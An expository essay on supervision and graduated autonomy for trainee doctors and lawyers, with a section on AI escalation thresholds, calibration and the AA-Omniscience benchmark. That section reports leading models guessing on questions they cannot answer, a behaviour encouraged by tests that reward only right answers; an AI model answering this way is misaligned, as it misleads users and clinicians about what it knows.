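The clinic should therefore escalate a message whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*/*h*. If a mistake is ten times as bad as having to do a review, the threshold is 90%, so the clinic in the example should send the 80% and 60% groups to a doctor.

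The method fails if the system is overconfident. If it is right about only 95% of the messages on which it is 99% confident, it will make 30 mistakes in that group instead of 6, and none of the thresholds in the table will catch them.

To decide when to escalate, a doctor or a machine needs both calibration and what Fraundorf and colleagues call resolution, the ability to tell one's stronger answers from one's weaker ones. A system that makes 72 mistakes in 1,000 messages would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every message a confidence of 92.8%, but it would have no resolution, so the doctor could not use its scores to decide which messages to read.

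### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests whether AI models decline to answer when they don't know the answer. An AI agent wrote its 6,000 factual questions, which cover six subject areas, from academic and industry sources. The main score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of guesses, rather than refusals, among the questions a model failed to answer correctly.

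In October and November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported how often four leading models guessed on questions they could not answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of these questions and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%, both at the setting that allows the most reasoning. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon on 4%.

The most accurate model guessed more than some less accurate ones. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, got the most questions right, 68%, but its main score was only 46. This implies that it got about 22% of questions wrong and declined only about one in ten. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best main score, 54. That score and its hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined the rest. Fable would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did less than about half as much harm as a right answer did good. In medicine,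 a wrong answer often does far more harm than that.

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate isn't enough to make a model useful. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate but was not among the top three on the main score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

The rate can also change quickly. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92%, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The later GPT-6.2 Astra was back up to 59%. A hospital that had learned how often one version responds that it doesn't know the answer would have to check again after an update.

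Trainees guess partly to protect their reputations. A model can guess without that motive, because its developer can encourage guessing through the choice of test. A test that counts only right answers gives guessing an advantage over declining to answer. AA-Omniscience removes that advantage by penalizing wrong answers, which is a good reason for benchmarks and medical examinations to include such a penalty.

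### Cases that nobody has labelled as hard

A static test can therefore measure part of discernment, namely whether a model declines questions it would get wrong and how well its confidence matches its accuracy on the kind of question tested. It can include thousands of questions, far more than the night calls any supervisor could review for one resident.

But such a test checks only whether the model can tell if it knows the answer to a given question, not whether the question is the right one. The man with a broken hip who tells a nurse that he has indigestion may be having a heart attack. If the nurse asks an AI system which antacid is safe with his other medicines, the system may be 99% confident and correct, but its confidence about the antacid has no bearing on whether he is having a heart attack. A good resident might notice his age and colour and ask for an ECG.

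Test designers could write such a case, in which a question about antacids conceals a heart attack. This would be a better test than one of obscure facts, and hospitals should want developers to use it. But it would cover only the traps its designers had thought of. Abstaining in a test also adds to nobody's workload, whereas a system that escalated 400 messages a day might overwhelm the clinic's doctors, who could start approving its suggestions without reading them.

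To find out whether a system misses cases in real work, reviewers have to check the cases it did not escalate. Suppose it handles 1,000 patients and refers 50 to a doctor. The doctor will find out how many of the 50 referrals were unnecessary, but will learn nothing about the other 950 patients. Escalation rates in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals have the same limitation. If reviewers check 300 of the 950 patients at random and find no case that the system should have referred, the rule of three puts the highest plausible miss rate at about 1%, or nine or ten of the 950. Reviewers may also fail to recognise a missed case if all they have to read is a correct answer, such as one about antacids.

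## Struggling trainees and the withdrawal of autonomy

A programme that gives residents more autonomy as their record improves also has to take some back when the record gets worse. It usually does this through remediation, a structured plan of extra teaching, closer supervision and reassessment. A resident in remediation still treats patients, but a senior doctor again watches work the resident had been doing alone.

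### From a first concern to a decision

The first sign that a trainee is struggling may be a bad rating, a complaint from a nurse or an error on a night shift. Some hospitals give supervisors a list of warning signs. Houston Methodist's *Struggling Learner Assessment* includes getting defensive about feedback, not understanding one's limitations and not seeking help when needed.

Next, someone has to work out what is wrong, since a resident who misses diagnoses may lack knowledge, reason badly or be depressed. Guerrasio, Garrity and Aagaard (2014), in *Learner deficits and academic outcomes of medical students, residents, fellows*, describe the University of Colorado's remediation programme, which starts with a standardised assessment. Teachers then write an individual plan of practice, feedback and reflection, and the programme ends with an independent reassessment. Independence matters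 because a coach who has spent months on a resident will want the plan to have worked.

The resident then returns to normal training, continues with the plan, goes on probation (a formal warning that dismissal may follow) or leaves. *Methods for working with problem residents in medical physics residency education* advises medical physics programmes to explain the process when residents start, or even when they apply, so that nobody has to invent rules during a dispute.

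In this invented example, Marsh is a second-year resident in internal medicine. He admits patients at night while the senior doctor is elsewhere in the hospital, which is level 3 on the five-level supervision scale. In October a nurse reports that he was slow to reconsider the diagnosis of a woman he was treating for pneumonia, who turned out to have a blood clot in her lung. The programme director checks his last 40 admissions and finds that the day team changed the main diagnosis in seven. The usual number for his classmates is two or three.

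The director asks whether the trainee is ill or has trouble at home, and he says no. His score on the yearly knowledge test is above average. An attending watches him admit four patients and notices that he stops asking questions once he has a plausible diagnosis. In an office afterwards, the trainee can list six other causes of breathlessness, so more reading is unlikely to help.

The written plan lasts 12 weeks. Before giving his first order for a patient, Marsh must write down his diagnosis, two alternatives and a finding that would count against each. He reviews cases with a coach for two hours a week. A senior doctor joins him for every new admission, which puts him back at level 2 for that task, but he stays at level 3 for patients whose diagnosis is settled. To regain his permission, he must have no more than three diagnoses changed in 40 admissions, judged by the diagnosis he wrote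 before the senior doctor commented. Two attendings who have never taught him must also watch him work and approve.

In January he has three changed diagnoses in 40, and both attendings approve. The count alone would be fairly weak evidence that he had improved. If he were still getting 17.5% of diagnoses wrong, as in October, he would have about a 6% chance of doing this well by luck. Results also tend to improve after a bad run, whether or not anyone intervenes. But the attendings saw him keep asking questions after he had found a plausible answer, which is what the plan was meant to teach. The competency committee returns him to level 3, and the director reviews his charts for another three months.

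If six of his diagnoses had been changed, the committee might have extended the plan or put him on probation. If his charts had described examinations he never did, the hospital would have had to investigate him for dishonesty, which coaching in diagnosis would not have addressed.

### How many struggle, recover and leave

*Problem Residents* (Dupras and colleagues, 2012) cites a survey by Yao and Wright, published in 2000, in which American internal medicine programme directors reported performance problems in 6.9% of their residents. The specialty's certifying board defines a "problem resident" as one whose behaviour requires the programme's leaders to intervene.

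A later survey of emergency medicine programmes, *What is the Prevalence and Success of Remediation of Emergency Medicine Residents?*, found 351 residents in remediation over three years, a prevalence of 4.4%. Nine in ten programmes had at least one resident in remediation. Programmes identified almost half of these residents in the second year of training and about a quarter in the first. The most common concern was medical knowledge (63%), followed by patient care (47%) and professionalism (32%), and many residents had more than one problem. Successful remediation took eight months on average.

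*Dutch dismissal practices* collects estimates that 4–7% of residents struggle in internal medicine, 18–21% in surgery and related specialties, and 9–23% in general practice. Some of the variation probably comes from definitions, because counting any temporary difficulty identifies more struggling residents than counting only formal plans. The ACGME counted 167,083 residents and fellows in the United States in 2024–2025, so even the two lower American rates would mean roughly 7,000 to 12,000 people.

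Most struggling trainees seem to recover. Guerrasio and colleagues report success with 90% of the 151 learners, from medical students to fully qualified doctors, who entered their programme between 2006 and 2012. Poor professionalism was the only problem that predicted probation, and it was more common among senior learners. Each hour that teachers spent with a learner was associated with about 3% lower odds of probation, which would roughly halve the odds after 20 hours if the reduction compounded. The extra hours may not have caused the lower odds, though, because nobody assigned them at random and teachers may spend less time with learners they have given up on.

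The 90% is also hard to interpret without a comparison group, since some of the learners would have improved anyway. And a school that is reluctant to fail people will report a high recovery rate.

It is harder to say how many residents leave because of poor performance. If remediation fails for a tenth of the residents who need it, the two American surveys would imply that it fails for between four and seven in every 1,000 residents. This is only a rough guess at how many leave, because the Colorado group included many people who were not residents, and not everyone who fails remediation leaves. In the Netherlands, 24 dismissed general practice residents challenged the decision between 2011 and 2020, according to *Unprofessional behaviour of GP residents leading to a dismissal dispute*. Twenty of them had first received remediation, such as coaching, repeated rotations or language courses.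 The count excludes residents who did not challenge their dismissal.

### Why supervisors pass trainees they doubt

Supervisors often pass trainees whose work they consider unsatisfactory, a problem that medical educators call "failure to fail". Dudek, Marks and Regehr (2005), in *Failure to Fail*, interviewed 21 supervisors in medicine and surgery at the University of Ottawa to find out why. Most were confident they could recognise a poor trainee, and they felt a duty to the public to act. One described asking, "Would we let this person operate on our father?" Yet five had never given a resident a failing evaluation, and only six could remember failing a medical student.

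The most common obstacle to failing a trainee was that supervisors had kept no record of the trainee's daily work, so they had only an impression to go on when the evaluation form was due. Others did not know what they should have written down. Supervisors also dreaded appeals. One resident appealed through all five levels over a couple of years, and although every level upheld the decision, the supervisor called the experience awful. Some supervisors would not fail a trainee if they knew of no remediation to offer. Dudek and her co-authors think supervisors were sometimes wrong about this and overestimated how much one failing evaluation would count against a trainee.

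Supervisors also checked their opinions with colleagues. One said it would be very difficult to fail a resident whom everyone else described as a star. Checking with colleagues can correct an unfair judgement, but if earlier supervisors also kept their doubts to themselves, each new one will find a clean record and add to it.

*Seeing But Not Believing* (Gingerich et al., 2020) found that the trouble with documenting poor work starts before supervisors fill out a form. Supervisors expected every trainee to learn and progress, so poor work surprised them and they looked for another explanation. As a result, they recognised the problem later and were less confident when they had to document it. The interviews involved volunteers at one university, who may not know all the reasons for what they did.

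The problem may be getting worse. *Failure to fail* (Rudland and Rennie, 2022) discusses a study by Swails and colleagues in which low evaluations became rarer over 15 years and junior staff gave fewer of them than senior staff. Rudland and Rennie note that better teaching could also explain the decline.

Programme directors face a similar choice at the end of training. In *Defining the “Problem Resident” and the Implications of the Unfixable Problem*, directors describe keeping residents whose problems they thought they could not fix. Most of these residents graduated. One director extended a resident's training, let him graduate, and told future employers that he should work somewhere without critically ill patients or a trauma centre. The director was honest with those employers, but the resident still had the same proof of completed training as his classmates.

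Failure to fail therefore makes completed training weaker evidence to a patient that a doctor is ready to work alone. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 residents are not ready. If programmes stop 40 of them, about 1% of graduates will be unready. If programmes stop only 10, the share rises to about 4%, and patients cannot see the difference from the certificate.

### Student conduct and later discipline

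Supervisors' written comments can still contain information that marks miss. Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues (2005), in *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School*, studied 235 doctors whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003, all graduates of three American medical schools. They compared these doctors with 469 graduates who had no disciplinary record, matched by school and approximate graduation year. Researchers who did not know which doctors had been disciplined then searched the student files for negative comments about behaviour.

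| In the medical school file | Disciplined doctors | Comparison doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Any unprofessional behaviour | 39.1% | 19.2% |
| Severe irresponsibility, such as unreliable attendance at clinic | 8.5% | 0.9% |
| Severe resistance to improvement, such as arguing with criticism | 8.5% | 2.6% |
| Failed at least one course at the first attempt | 25.1% | 12.8% |

Unprofessional behaviour tripled the odds of later discipline (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.8) after adjustment for grades, admission test scores, sex and specialty. For severe irresponsibility the odds were 8.5 times as high, but this estimate is based on only 24 doctors and has a wide confidence interval (1.8 to 40.1). Low admission test scores and failed courses in the first two years also predicted discipline, but less strongly. Scores on the first part of the licensing examination did not detectably improve the prediction,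 although almost 30% of the doctors were missing either these scores or their college science grades.

The comparison favours conduct over knowledge because boards mostly punish misconduct. Nearly three-quarters of the violations involved unprofessional behaviour, including drug use, crimes and sexual misconduct, and only 6% involved incompetence or ill health. But the Pennsylvania and Medicare studies found that examination scores weakly predict patients' deaths, so conduct and examination scores seem to be signs of different dangers.

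A school also could not use such comments to decide whom to expel. Suppose boards eventually discipline one graduate in 100. Among 1,000 graduates, about four of the ten who were disciplined would have unprofessional behaviour on file, but so would about 190 of the 990 who were not. The comments are therefore a better reason to watch and help a student than to expel one.

A larger study, *Performance during internal medicine residency training and subsequent disciplinary action* (2008), followed 66,171 internists and compared their annual ratings as residents and their certification scores with later discipline. Poor results on both behavioural and cognitive measures predicted discipline. The study left out doctors who never obtained the certificate, so it may have missed some of the weakest. But it provides stronger support for residency ratings than the studies of patients' deaths and complications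 do, and it suggests that an examination also identifies some of the doctors whom boards later discipline.

### Why American courts defer to teachers

A trainee who loses their place may sue. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978). Charlotte Horowitz was a medical student in Kansas City with excellent academic results, but her teachers complained about her clinical work, erratic attendance and personal hygiene. The school put her on probation for her final year, then warned that it would dismiss her unless she improved radically.

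The school let her appeal by spending time with seven practising doctors from outside. Two thought she should graduate on schedule, three wanted her to continue on probation, and two recommended dropping her at once. After further poor reports from surgery and emergency rotations, the school dismissed her. She argued that it owed her a hearing.

All nine justices agreed that she had received enough procedure. The majority went further and held that an academic dismissal needs no formal hearing. A hearing helps to establish whether someone did a particular thing, such as attack a police officer. Experts use many observations to judge whether a student has the clinical ability to be a doctor, and the majority thought courtroom methods poorly suited to that judgement. They also feared that hearings would turn teachers and students into opponents.

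Horowitz's adviser had testified that Horowitz thought she could become a doctor by reading books. Justice Powell added that a school makes an academic judgement when it assesses a student's skills by observing them in practice, just as it does when it grades an essay. So the court gave observed clinical work the same standing as an examination mark.

A school must still follow a fair procedure when it dismisses a student for academic reasons. Horowitz's school had told her plainly that her teachers were dissatisfied and that she might not graduate, and it had decided carefully. Justice White thought a student must also have a chance to give her side. A student accused of misconduct is owed more, at least notice of the charge and an opportunity to answer it. The U.S. Supreme Court later heard the case of a student whom the University of Michigan dismissed after he failed an important written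 examination. It left room for courts to overturn an academic decision that departs so far from accepted norms that the faculty cannot have used professional judgement.

The line between poor work and misconduct is often unclear. Justice Marshall thought the school had dismissed Horowitz largely for her conduct, and that labeling the dismissal academic should not decide how much procedure she was due. The majority answered that hygiene and punctuality can matter as much to a doctor's work as taking a patient's history. A law review note, *Academic Dismissal of State Medical Student Does Not Require Formal Hearing*, criticized the decision for obscuring how much protection students have. The uncertainty affects many struggling residents, because their problems often include professionalism.

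The constitutional rule applies to public institutions, and residents, as employees, may have further rights under a contract. Still, an American supervisor who keeps dated notes and warns the trainee early has less reason to worry about a court ruling than about the time an appeal will take.

### What remediation assumes

When Marsh goes back to level 3, nobody asks him to prove again that he can read an ECG. The committee assumes that he is the same person who could do it in October, and that the plan changed one habit and left his other skills alone. It also expects him to remember being corrected and to apply the lesson to patients with abdominal pain, although most of his practice was with breathless ones. (A regulator can suspend a driverless car company's permit too, but engineers then fix the fault by changing the software, and an update may alter behaviour that the earlier record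 covered.)

The supervisors Gingerich and colleagues studied expected trainees to learn, and saw underperformance as a failure to progress even under closer supervision. They attributed it to illness, a life event or a learning disorder, or to a lack of interest, insight or humility. Some of these causes are temporary, and a programme can wait for them to pass. A resident who rejects every correction is harder to help. Students whom Papadakis and colleagues classed as severely resistant to improvement had about three times the usual odds of later being disciplined by a medical board.

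## Articling in Canada, and pupillage and qualifying work experience in England

Trainee lawyers, like residents, do real work under a qualified person, but what that person must certify at the end varies a great deal. In western Canada, the supervising lawyer attests that the student is ready to practise. In England and Wales, the solicitor who signs off a candidate's two years of work mainly confirms that the candidate had the chance to learn, and candidates must show their competence by passing an examination.

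### Articling in Ontario

Ontario admits nearly half of Canada's new lawyers each year, according to the online legal magazine Slaw. Its law graduates must pass two written exams and complete a period of supervised work, usually articling. Legal Line's *Articling program* puts the term at eight to ten consecutive months with a principal, a lawyer whom the Law Society of Ontario has approved to train students.

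The province's rules of conduct require principals to give students meaningful training, involve them in practical legal work and teach them the profession's traditions and ethics. In *Teaching and Mentoring Candidates* (2013), the Law Society of Upper Canada, as the regulator was then called, asks principals to make the placement as varied "as is possible in your practice". A principal who handles only house sales can therefore meet the standard with a nine-month placement in that work alone. A surgical resident, by contrast, must complete a minimum number of each of several kinds of operation, whatever the hospital specialises in.

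Principals file different documents at the end of articling depending on the province. The Law Society of British Columbia asks the principal and student to certify that they have completed their obligations under the articling agreement, according to *How to obtain an articling position*. The Law Society of Newfoundland and Labrador has used a checklist of skills and experience, along with certificates of completion from both the principal and the student. British Columbia and four other provinces also require the principal to attest that the student is fit and ready to become a lawyer, which is much closer to an entrustment decision.

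Because a graduate can't article without a principal, law firms limit the number of new lawyers when they decide how many students to hire. Ontario's regulator created the Law Practice Program because there were too few articling places for graduates. Candidates take a four-month course and then a four-month work placement, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Law Practice Program*. They can qualify with half the supervised work of the shortest articling term, though they still need someone to offer them a placement.

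In December 2018 the Law Society of Ontario decided to keep both routes. Its *Law Society approves lawyer licensing path that maintains transitional training, with enhancements* (2018) also announced plans to require pay for placements, with limited exceptions, and to monitor them through audits or other checks. A pay requirement would help graduates who can't afford to work unpaid. Audits would give the regulator some evidence about a placement beyond what the graduate and supervisor report.

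### Canadian plans to replace the bar examination

Ontario has set written bar examinations since 1959. In September 2025 a committee of its law society proposed replacing them with a mandatory skills course, which it considered better and cheaper than revising the examinations. The Canadian Press' *More consultations planned on proposal to replace Ontario bar exam with course* (2026) reports that the committee received more than 400 submissions. Many respondents feared the public would think the change lowered standards. Others said the regulator should test the skills lawyers now need, whatever the format. The committee plans another consultation and hopes to present a model for approval by the end of 2027.

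Several other provinces have already switched. British Columbia's first students started the new course in autumn 2026 (Loriggio, 2026, *First batch of B.C. law students takes course over bar exam*). The Practice Readiness Education Program (PREP) takes 11 weeks full-time or 33 weeks part-time and ends in an assessment that students must pass. British Columbia's old course required two written examinations and four skills assessments.

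The provinces that use PREP still require articling, and five of them may ask principals to assess students in more detail. In June 2026, their law societies and the body that runs the course published the Western Canada Competency Profile Working Group's *Consultation on Implementing the Western Canada Competency Profile*. It acknowledges that principals must already attest that a student is ready, although most have no training in assessment and little guidance on what readiness means.

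The working group bases its plan on Miller's pyramid. Students would first take the course, where they would learn the law and show their skills in exercises, and then spend nine months using those skills in a law office. At the start, the principal and student would agree on a plan covering 23 competencies. Halfway through, the student would rate their own performance on each one and the principal would comment. At the end, the principal would state that the student had reached entry level on all 23 or list the ones where the student had not. The law society could then extend the articling term or have the student complete part of it at another workplace.

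At entry level, a student performs routine tasks independently and copes with moderately complex situations. This standard resembles a hospital's supervision levels, but the principal would apply it to abilities rather than to pieces of work. Hospital supervisors struggled with similar lists of abilities, and principals may find emotional intelligence, which is on the Canadian list, just as hard to rate. Some of the 104 people in the working group's focus groups also doubted that every workplace could cover all 23 items on the list.

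The five law societies have not decided whether to go ahead. They have since renamed the list Competencies for Entry to Legal Practice, and the Law Society of British Columbia's *Western Canada Competency Profile* tells principals they don't need to do anything yet. Newfoundland has already made a similar change. In March 2026, the Law Society of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Notice to Principals* told principals to rate students' competencies on a standard scale instead of confirming that students had completed a list of tasks.

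### What articling students report

Five law societies ran a survey on articling in May and June 2024. The Law Society of Manitoba's *Articling Program Assessment* (2025) compares the answers of 1,198 current and recent articling students, most of whom were practising lawyers by then, with those of 750 principals, recruiters and mentors.

| | Students and new lawyers | Principals, recruiters and mentors |
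|---|---|---|
| Students are prepared or very prepared for entry-level practice | 46% | 71% |
| Strongly agree that training in ethics and professionalism was adequate | 37% | 65% |
| Strongly agree that training in managing client relationships was adequate | 25% | 42% |
| Strongly agree that training in dispute resolution was adequate | 18% | 36% |
| Students worked in only one area of practice | 18% | 15% |
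| Students experienced discrimination or harassment while articling or being recruited | 29% | 15% |

The gap in the first row casts some doubt on a system that relies on the principal's attestation. However, the principals and students did not necessarily work together, and beginners may underrate themselves. Doctors' ratings of their own ability are also unreliable, so the students' answers can't show that 54% of them were unready. The gap does suggest that many principals would vouch for a student who feels unprepared.

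Training was also uneven, with 35% of students covering most of the core areas of practice and nearly a fifth seeing only one. Only 22% of students strongly agreed that they had received regular feedback on their work, and 44% of principals, recruiters and mentors named lack of time for mentoring as a major difficulty.

Under-reporting may explain part of the gap on mistreatment, because 61% of the students who experienced it did not report it. More than half of those who did not report it gave fear of reprisal as a reason.

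Only 14% to 19% of the students and new lawyers who received the survey answered it, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Even if none of the others had been mistreated, which is unlikely, the rate among everyone invited would be about 5%. Earlier surveys found similar levels. CBA National's *Articling system rife with harassment* reports a rate of 32% for Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba in 2019. *Survey finds 21 per cent of articling students face harassment, discrimination* (Robinson, 2018) reports that about one in five respondents to an Ontario survey had faced harassing comments or conduct. Of the 5,242 current and recent students surveyed, 1,471 responded. The Lawyer's Daily's *Law Society of Ontario vows to crack down on harassment* (2018) adds that just over one in six reported unequal treatment because of their personal characteristics.

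Preparation may be improving. The Legal Education Society of Alberta's *2024 Articling Student Survey Results* reports that half of respondents who had finished articling felt prepared for practice, more than in 2019. The rate of mistreatment in Alberta had hardly changed. The Law Society of British Columbia's *Articling survey* describes that province's response, which includes compulsory training for principals and a pilot scheme for students whose placements have become untenable.

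### The two halves of pupillage

Barristers in England and Wales argue cases in court and give specialist advice. About 80% are self-employed and work from chambers, which are groups of barristers who share premises and staff. Entrants to the profession must complete a pupillage, normally a year long, in chambers or with an employer.

In the first half of pupillage, the pupil follows a supervisor to hearings and client meetings and drafts opinions and court documents for the supervisor to correct, but can't yet take cases. In the second half, the pupil may advise clients and appear in court under supervision. A pupil in criminal work may appear alone in a magistrates' court with the supervisor available by telephone, which is roughly level 3 on the hospital scale. Pupillage is therefore a form of graduated autonomy, but with one large formal step instead of the many small steps of a residency.

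Most pupils also want a tenancy, a permanent place in their chambers. The members who decide whether to offer one have often seen the pupil's work, and they will share a name and clients with whomever they choose. They therefore have more reason to judge carefully than a Canadian principal signing a form about a student who is about to leave. Deciding who gets a tenancy also gives them great power over the pupil.

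*Independent review of bullying, harassment and sexual harassment at the Bar* (Harman, 2025) examined how some barristers and clerks abuse that power. Clerks manage barristers' diaries and help allocate their work. Pupils face fierce competition for their places, and Harman writes that supervisors and clerks then "hold the keys to their tenancies". One pupil told Harman that a clerk came into the pupil's room in her first week and said she needed to sleep with him. Another respondent described a clerk who filled a pupil's diary with back-to-back trials because he disliked something the pupil had said at a party.

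The review drew on 185 written submissions and many meetings, so it can't establish how common such treatment is among pupils. In a 2023 survey that Harman cites, 56% of barristers had neither experienced nor observed bullying, harassment or discrimination at work. But the risk to pupils comes from the structure of pupillage as well as from bad individuals. The Bar Standards Board (2025), which regulates barristers, agreed in its response that the root causes lie in the profession's culture and in power imbalances, including between pupils and supervisors.

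Harman proposes a "lifeboat" scheme to move pupils to other chambers when bullying or harassment makes it impossible for them to stay. She would also make it serious misconduct for members of chambers to have sex with their pupils. The *Action plan for implementing the Harman report* says that the Bar Council, which represents barristers, appointed Maria Miller as its first Commissioner for Conduct in January 2026.

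A lifeboat scheme, which would let pupils finish their training elsewhere, would protect them and make the training record more trustworthy. Residents hesitate to call a senior doctor who also evaluates them, and a pupil has even more reason to hide a missed deadline from someone who can end the pupil's career. Pupils who could finish elsewhere would risk less by admitting a mistake.

### What a solicitor confirms about qualifying work experience

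Solicitors advise clients directly on matters such as house purchases, company deals and divorces. Until 2021, most qualified through a two-year training contract with a law firm or other employer. That year, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) introduced a new route that requires every candidate to pass the Solicitors Qualifying Examination (SQE). The first part of the exam is multiple-choice questions on the law, and the second uses set exercises to test skills such as interviewing a client, drafting and advocacy.

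Candidates also need a degree or its equivalent, a finding by the SRA that their character is suitable, and two years of qualifying work experience (QWE). The SRA's *Employers and qualifying work experience* allows candidates to gain QWE at up to four organisations, paid or unpaid, before or after the examination. Paralegal work counts, as does time in a student law clinic or an office abroad that does no work in English law, but simulated work does not.

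A solicitor, or a law firm's compliance officer, then has to confirm three things:

- how long the work lasted
- that it involved providing legal services and gave the candidate the opportunity to develop at least two of the competences in the SRA's statement of what solicitors should be able to do
- that no issues arose that call the candidate's character and suitability into question, or what those issues were.

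The SRA's guidance states explicitly that the confirming solicitor does not judge whether the candidate is competent, how good the training was or how well the candidate worked. Even a solicitor who doubts the candidate's character should confirm the period and report the details separately. The SRA's *COLPs confirming qualifying work experience* repeats to compliance officers that the examination will assess competence.

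Suppose Hughes spends two years as a paralegal on flight-delay claims. She looks up regulations and drafts several nearly identical letters a day, and never meets a client. Rees spends a year interviewing tenants at a law centre and another helping to run employment cases at a firm. Legal research and drafting are two competences, so Hughes's time qualifies, as does Rees's. Even if Hughes's supervisor thinks her letters are poor, the solicitor should still confirm the two years.

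That solicitor may never have worked with her. Someone from outside the organisation can confirm QWE after reviewing the candidate's work and getting feedback from the supervisor. When the SRA consulted on this rule, critics asked whether an outsider would know enough. The SRA replied in *A new route to qualification* that what mattered was whether the person could be satisfied that the candidate had had the opportunity to develop the competences. That answer is reasonable because the outsider has so little to confirm.

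### Time served, access and judgement

QWE therefore certifies time served, as critics of legal apprenticeships complain, but the SRA designed it that way and tests competence by examination instead. This holds all candidates to the same standard. Supervisors don't decide who qualifies, so they can't pass trainees who should fail, a problem known in medical schools as "failure to fail". Trainees may also find it easier to ask for help from a supervisor who won't be assessing them.

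The medical evidence gives this arrangement some support, because examination scores slightly predicted patients' outcomes and most supervisors' ratings did not. The second part of the SQE also resembles the Canadian skills examination that predicted complaints about doctors. But all those doctors had completed long and closely regulated training, so the findings don't show that an examination makes up for two years spent writing letters about flight delays.

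The SQE also can't show how a candidate behaves over months of ordinary work. Someone who worked beside Hughes for two years would know whether she admits mistakes, returns calls and stops to ask when a client's story doesn't make sense. Hospital supervisors give great weight to these qualities, and unprofessional behaviour at medical school predicted later discipline. The confirming solicitor has to mention conduct serious enough to raise a question about character, but knowledge of less serious carelessness stays with the employer and perhaps a future referee.

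QWE does more for access than articling or pupillage. A graduate who can't get a training contract can qualify from a paralegal job, so a shortage of training contracts no longer determines who becomes a solicitor. It may still determine who works as one, since the SRA points out that an employer can keep a newly qualified solicitor in the same role, which could be a paralegal's.

Defenders of supervised practice argue that it teaches client handling and judgement that nobody can learn from books. This is plausible, particularly for work with quick feedback. A student can see when they have frightened a client in an interview, and may get a muddled letter back with corrections the same afternoon. But mistakes in a will may not come to light until the client dies, long after the student has left. Kahneman and Klein distrust experience gained from work like this, where feedback comes so late.

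However, the Canadian surveys offer the defenders only modest support. Client handling should be what articling teaches best, yet only a quarter of students strongly agreed that their training in it was adequate, though others may have agreed less strongly. The surveys recorded lawyers' opinions of the training but not how their clients fared. That would be hard to measure, since a good lawyer can lose a weak case and confidentiality hides much of the work.

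### The evidence a hospital would ask for

The supervised periods in law can lead to a much wider permission than a resident gets when a hospital lets them manage births alone, but they produce much less evidence than the observations, case discussions and chart checks the hospital collects first.

| | Usual length | Who signs | What they certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articling in the five provinces | About 12 months, including the course | The principal | The student is fit and ready to become a lawyer |
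| Pupillage | 12 months | The chambers or employer | The pupil has completed the training satisfactorily |
| QWE | Two years | A solicitor or compliance officer | The work lasted long enough and offered the chance to develop at least two competences |
| A hospital's entrustment decision | Varies with the resident | A committee | The resident can do one activity with a stated amount of supervision |

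Law offices could copy the hospitals' method for some of their work. To decide whether a student can interview new clients facing eviction, three lawyers might watch a total of ten of the student's interviews and compare the student's notes with what they heard. One of them could then ask the student what to do if a client proposes to lie in court. If the answer was good, the student could see such clients alone, and a lawyer would read the notes the next morning.

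A large firm or a busy law centre could manage this, but a sole practitioner has no colleagues to help judge a student and can't bill a client for the hours spent watching one. Many legal matters last longer than a placement, so a student may draft the first letter in a dispute and never see the settlement. A student who has earned trust with eviction cases still receives a licence that covers murder trials and company mergers. The regulator relies on new lawyers to turn down work beyond their competence, although none of the three certificates requires a test of whether they can recognise such work.

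## Oregon's licence by supervised portfolio instead of a bar examination

Oregon lets law graduates earn a full licence through supervised work instead of a bar examination. The state's Supreme Court approved this route, the Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE), in November 2023, and the first candidates applied in May 2024. Candidates work for a licensed lawyer and send samples of their work to the state's Board of Bar Examiners. The examiners judge competence from these samples, whereas England tests it with an examination.

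Oregon still offers the bar examination. The Oregon State Bar's *SPPE Home* explains that the designers of the portfolio route wanted to protect clients by measuring competence adequately, and to reduce unnecessary and unfair barriers to a licence. The drafters first called it a "Supervised Practice Pathway". According to explanatory notes from the Oregon State Bar, a committee changed the name because it thought the graded portfolio mattered at least as much as the hours of supervised practice.

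### What candidates do

Candidates must first find an employer and a supervisor. The Oregon State Bar requires that the supervisor has been an active member for the previous two years, normally has no record of public discipline, and is not an immediate relative of the candidate. The employer must usually offer at least 20 hours a week and pay what other recent law graduates earn. After a character check, the candidate receives a provisional licence.

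That licence is a form of graduated autonomy. Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Handbook for Provisional Licensees* (2026) allows candidates to interview clients, negotiate and question witnesses before trial without the supervisor present, if the supervisor agrees. The supervisor signs every court filing and remains responsible for guiding the candidate and for the quality of the work. A candidate may represent a private client alone in court if the supervisor, judge and client consent, but not in a felony case, a commitment proceeding or an appeal argument.

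| Requirement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Supervised work and related training | 675 hours, counting at most 40 hours of legal work a week |
| Legal writing | Eight pieces, three of them at least 1,500 words long, each covering a legal issue that the others do not |
| Client interviews or advice sessions | Two, led by the candidate |
| Negotiations | Two, led by the candidate |
| Professional ethics | A passing score in a national ethics examination, or ten graded journal entries |
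| Classes and other activities | 15 hours on areas of practice, 10 on diversity, inclusion or access to justice, and up to 4 on the programme itself |

A full-time candidate could complete the required hours in about 17 weeks, but in the first year nobody qualified in less than seven months. Candidates have to find suitable work to submit and go through at least two grading sessions, about three months apart.

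The supervisor listens to the candidate's interviews and negotiations, or reads any conducted in writing, then fills in a form and confirms that the candidate led with little or no help. Candidates don't have to win a negotiation. Supervisors give them credit for telling a client that they need to look something up, which rewards the discernment that hospital supervisors look for in residents. A candidate whose job offers no suitable clients or opponents can interview a volunteer who plays a client, or negotiate by email with another candidate.

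### How the examiners grade a portfolio

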